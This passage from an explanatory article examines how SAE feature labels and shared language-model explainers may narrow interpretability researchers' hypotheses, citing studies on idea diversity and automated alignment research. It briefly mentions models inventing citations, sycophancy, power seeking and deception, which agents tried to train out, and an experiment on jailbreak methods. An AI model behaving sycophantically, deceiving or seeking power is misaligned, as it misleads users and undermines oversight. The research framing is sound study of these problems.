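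For 17 of the 20 features, the name that best matched the feature's activity predicted ratings better than the worst-matching name. Together, the best-matching names had an *R*² of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the worst. Writing several names for a feature and keeping the one that best matches its activity therefore avoids much of the loss in predictive accuracy that a bad name would cause.

Selecting features before naming them also lets researchers measure this loss by comparing predictions from the 20 features with predictions from their names. *R*² was 0.06 lower with the names for the restaurant reviews, and there was no loss for the speeches. This is one of the few direct measures of narrowing, because it compares the names with the features they describe. In these two collections, ordinary phrases kept most or all of the predictive information in the selected features.

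Even the small loss for reviews may not come from unnamed features. The names may have been imperfect, or GPT-4o mini may have applied them badly. It also gave only yes-or-no answers, while a feature can be active to different degrees. If careful names, applied more accurately, did not remove such a loss, the feature would be a good candidate for one with no ordinary name. The researcher would still know that it predicts the outcome and is worth studying further.

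### From texts to the inside of a network

Most of these studies use SAEs to analyze text, not to explain how a network works. In the headline study, surprise only has to predict clicks; the embedding model need not use the surprise feature in its own computations. Jiang and colleagues ran Grok-4's answers through a different model, so their results describe what Grok-4 writes but don't identify which part of Grok-4 is responsible for it.

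Researchers could follow the same order with a network's own features. Suppose a network sometimes invents citations. A researcher could record its SAE feature activations on 5,000 answers, use lasso to select the 20 features that best predict an invented citation, and only then ask an explainer to name them. Even if the explainer gave one the bland label "academic text", it would stay on her list, whereas an auditor searching a million labels would probably skip it.

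Checking the names would be harder than in the headline study, because a reader can see whether a headline mentions surprise but can't tell from a text whether a feature is regulating the network's confidence. A feature might also predict invented citations without causing them, perhaps because it responds to obscure subjects on which the network makes more mistakes. The researcher would need to remove or amplify the feature and see whether the number of invented citations changed. Lindsey and colleagues used such interventions to confirm that their model planned its rhymes in advance.

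Given the poor results for known concepts, an SAE feature that leads the researcher to the right explanation may still not be the best tool for detecting the problem afterwards. She could use the SAE to learn what to look for, then train a separate classifier on the network's original activations to detect it.

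## Whether shared models lead researchers to the same hypotheses

Checking explanations one at a time won't reveal homogenization, which is a fall in the variety of hypotheses that researchers consider as a group.

Suppose ten research groups are trying to explain a network's behavior, and each has a 10 percent chance of thinking of any given hypothesis. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one group thinks of it is

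1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

Now suppose all ten groups rely on the same language model. It proposes half of the possible hypotheses with a probability of 20 percent each and never proposes the other half. The average chance for each group is still 10 percent, so no group does worse than before. But the expected share of hypotheses that at least one group considers falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45.

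The gap widens as more groups are added. Together, a hundred groups would consider nearly every hypothesis if they worked independently, but at most half if they shared the model.

The loss of variety in hypotheses does harm when research groups agree before anyone has tested the alternatives, but groups should agree once the evidence has ruled those alternatives out.

### How many different ideas a model produces

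Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing, such as how to reduce factual errors. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. An idea counted as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were not duplicates, and new ones became rarer as the model generated more.

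Yet expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the model's best ideas as more novel than ideas from 49 human researchers. A model can evidently produce ideas that look novel individually while repeating the same 200 ideas. The higher novelty ratings did not guarantee better research. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers carried out ideas from both sources, and the human ideas then scored higher on many measures.

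Each person wrote only one idea, so there is no human duplicate rate to compare with the model's. A person who had to write 4,000 ideas on one topic would also repeat some. Si and colleagues gave people and the model the same mix of topics, partly because a model left to choose might pick safer ones. This made the ratings fairer, but it meant the study could not test whether models narrow research through their choice of topics.

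Using several models would help only if they produced different ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

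These numbers are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for randomly paired answers from the whole collection, but two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering method did. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it does.

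Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They had 15 mostly newer models write 750 metaphors about time, and a language model noted what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. To summarize the variety, they used an effective number of ideas,

*N* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of idea *i*. Two equally common ideas give an *N* of 2. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, *N* was only 1.86. It was 6.23 when they included answers that offered several metaphors to choose from.

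Paulo and colleagues' instruction not to list several possibilities could therefore hide ideas that an explainer would otherwise have mentioned.

It is unclear whether people would give more varied answers. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so the models may reflect a common human choice. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left them out.

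Asking for a metaphor also differs from asking what activates a feature, because any metaphor is acceptable, while good excerpts should push every explainer toward the same description. The results are most relevant when the excerpts fit several descriptions and the explainer chooses between them based on its prior.

### What happens when scientists use AI

Models that write similar answers don't necessarily lead researchers to study similar things. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for narrowing in what scientists published. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI.

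The researchers turned the papers into embeddings and measured the "diameter" of the region that a sample of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for those that didn't, and it was smaller in over 70 percent of more than 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that more people worked on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

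This is a correlation. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, so the data may have led scientists both to work in those areas and to use AI. Most of the period studied was also before large language models, and common methods included support vector machines and convolutional networks, which analyze data but don't suggest hypotheses in words. The study left out computer science, which includes most interpretability research.

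*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to score higher on measures of novelty and to receive more citations. This is also a correlation, and it is compatible with the narrowing, because each paper could combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group were concentrated in fewer areas.

Experiments on writing come closer to testing cause and effect. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He (2024), who found that writing with a language model trained to follow instructions made the content of the texts less varied. They also cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who reported that generative AI made individuals more creative but made their writing less diverse as a group. These results make it plausible that language models also make researchers' hypotheses more alike, though hypotheses about a network, unlike essays or stories, have to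 be tested against its activations.

### How one model's labels reach many researchers

Interpretability researchers can get the same hypotheses from one explainer without each running it. They can read its labels in a public library such as Neuronpedia, or search for features by label and see only those whose labels match the wording of the search.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents a tool for exploring such labels. GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of each of 36,864 SAE features in the small model SmolLM2, based on up to 16 excerpts per feature. The tool embeds the descriptions and draws a map that places features with similar descriptions close together.

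The prompt marked the active tokens with double angle brackets, and several descriptions treat the brackets as part of the original text. One refers to "short interface/command tokens highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The case study then lists placeholder markers made of these brackets among the concepts it found. Some web pages do contain such brackets, but GPT-5 mini probably mistook the prompt's marks for part of the excerpts. Every research group that relied on these descriptions would inherit the mistake. Groups that used different prompts would be less likely to share it, and comparing their labels could expose it.

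Searching by label can also lead researchers to study the same features. Suppose ten researchers each want to examine 20 of the 36,864 features. If they chose at random, they would examine almost 200 different features. If they all searched for "deception" and read the first 20 results, they would all examine the same 20. The search is sensible, since most randomly chosen features have nothing to do with deception, but all ten researchers would miss the same deception-related features that had been mislabeled.

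A map of features could widen the search by showing people features they hadn't thought to look for. Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a rare feature for dashes and list markers this way. However, a feature's position on the map depends on its description, so an unusual feature with a bland label would appear among other features with bland labels.

None of these studies counted the different hypotheses that interpretability researchers, or the agents working for them, considered. The concern about shared labels is therefore based on how people use them rather than on a measured loss of variety.

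### Agents and people working on the same problems

The closest measurements come from a related kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported on agents that looked for ways to train unwanted behavior out of language models. The ten behaviors included sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and power seeking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it and posted the result to a forum and leaderboard that the other four could read.

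The agents proposed 1,601 methods, but methods for the same behavior were often similar. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The shared model is only one possible cause of the convergence. The agents working on each behavior also had the same literature review, and Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant approach in the literature. The forum also encouraged agents to build on each other's successes. In an ablation on sycophancy, the best method closed 23.3 percent of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1 percent without it. That comparison used a single run for each setup and did not measure variety. To isolate the effect of the model, researchers would have to compare teams using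 one model against teams using several, keeping the papers and the forum the same.

The agents converged partly in response to evidence. On two behaviors, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization once it performed better. Across all ten behaviors, scores kept improving while variety stayed flat or fell slightly, so trying similar methods didn't stop progress. But these agents could use several benchmarks to check whether a method worked. An explainer that gives the label "plural nouns" may not get such corrective feedback, because the usual tests can give high scores to labels that are too broad.

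Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors that people worked on. People had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison measured success at fixing the behaviors, so it doesn't show whether people or agents considered a wider range of ideas.

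Language models also rated the novelty of individual ideas out of 100. On sycophancy, the agents' winning method scored 39 and the human ideas 36. On power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. These ratings compare each idea with earlier research, so 30 ideas could all score well while resembling one another.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, which was to train a model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The human participants could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their proposals, but the concept had to be their own. Reading the same papers may have led the people and the agents to the same approach.

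### How independent people are

The 65 percent figure in the opening example assumes, too generously, that people's ideas are independent. Researchers take similar courses, read the same popular papers and learn the same vocabulary. Reviewers in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues noted that human ideas tended to focus on common problems and datasets, and that some applied or combined existing techniques. People also reused short labels such as "plural nouns" in McCann's data.

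Suppose that people can think of only 60 percent of the possible hypotheses, each with a probability of one in six. Each group's average chance is still 10 percent, but the expected share that at least one of ten groups considers is now

0.6 × (1 − (5/6)¹⁰) = 0.50.

Replacing these people with the shared model would lower the figure by 5 percentage points instead of 20. If the model could generate 70 percent of hypotheses, again with an average chance of 10 percent, it would do better than these people. Nobody knows the real proportions, so a finding that models repeat themselves doesn't by itself show that they narrow research.

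People and models may also miss different hypotheses. A person who studies poetry might recognize a feature for a particular meter that an explainer labels "literary text", and the explainer might recognize a programming convention she has never seen. Using both could produce more varied hypotheses than using either alone, as long as the person doesn't simply adopt the explainer's answer.

### Keeping hypotheses varied

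The benefit of giving groups different models depends on whether the models miss the same hypotheses. Suppose five of the groups in the opening example switch to a second model that proposes only the half of the hypotheses that the first never proposes. The share of hypotheses that at least one group considers rises from 45 percent to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If the second model has the same gaps as the first, the share stays at 45 percent.

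Real models probably fall between these extremes. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to one request and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. They would have come from one model if different models never gave similar answers, and from about 22, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate, if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. A laboratory choosing explainers could measure how much their explanations of its own features overlap instead of assuming that models from different companies produce different explanations.

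Asking one model many times also helps, though it can't supply hypotheses that the model never proposes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 200 distinct ideas on a topic, whereas a one-shot explanation gives a single hypothesis.

Researchers can ask a model for variety directly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor, with 12 subjects and 15 models. In one, they asked the model to work out what most language models would write and take a different approach. In another, they asked it to answer as a poet known for startling images. The embeddings of the answers became much more varied, and under the most effective prompts the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

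The evidence for more ideas was weaker. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to about 4, but a change that small could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labeling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent, which makes the count harder to trust. So a prompt for unusual explanations might produce new hypotheses or only stranger wording, and a researcher would have to test the explanations on new text to find out.

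A filter on novelty had a clearer effect on the agents' methods. Chen and colleagues ran new teams of agents that could test a proposal only if a language model gave it a surprise score above 60. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking, and they did at least as well on the benchmarks as methods found without the filter. But in a separate audit with simulated conversations, the novel method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Such a filter compares each idea only with earlier work, so ten groups could all pass it with the same new idea.

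Starting from different human ideas produced only temporary variety. In an experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Chen and colleagues compared teams of agents that started with no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones, with seven teams of each kind. They sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy, the base-2 logarithm of the effective number of families among recent methods. Entropy is 0 bits when every method belongs to one family and 3 bits when all eight are equally common.

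Teams with five human ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, equivalent to about 3.7 and 2.8 equally common families. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families. The extra variety didn't lead to higher scores. An interpretability group that hands its hypotheses to agents might lose those hypotheses just as quickly, unless it requires the agents to test each one properly before moving on.

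People could instead write down their own hypotheses before they see the model's. Suppose each of the ten groups does this and has an independent 5 percent chance of thinking of any given hypothesis. For the half of the hypotheses that the shared model never proposes, the probability that at least one group thinks of a given one rises from zero to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. For the other half, it rises from 89 to 94 percent. The average across all hypotheses rises from 45 to 67 percent, even though each person is only half as likely to think of a hypothesis as in the original example. The gain would be smaller if people tended to miss the same hypotheses.

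Writing down hypotheses before seeing the explainer's labels should help most when a plausible label would otherwise stop someone from looking further. An experiment could test this by giving 20 groups the same features and excerpts. Ten groups would see the labels from the start, and the other ten only after recording their own hypotheses. Researchers could then count the different hypotheses in each set of ten groups and check how many correctly predict the features' activations on new text.
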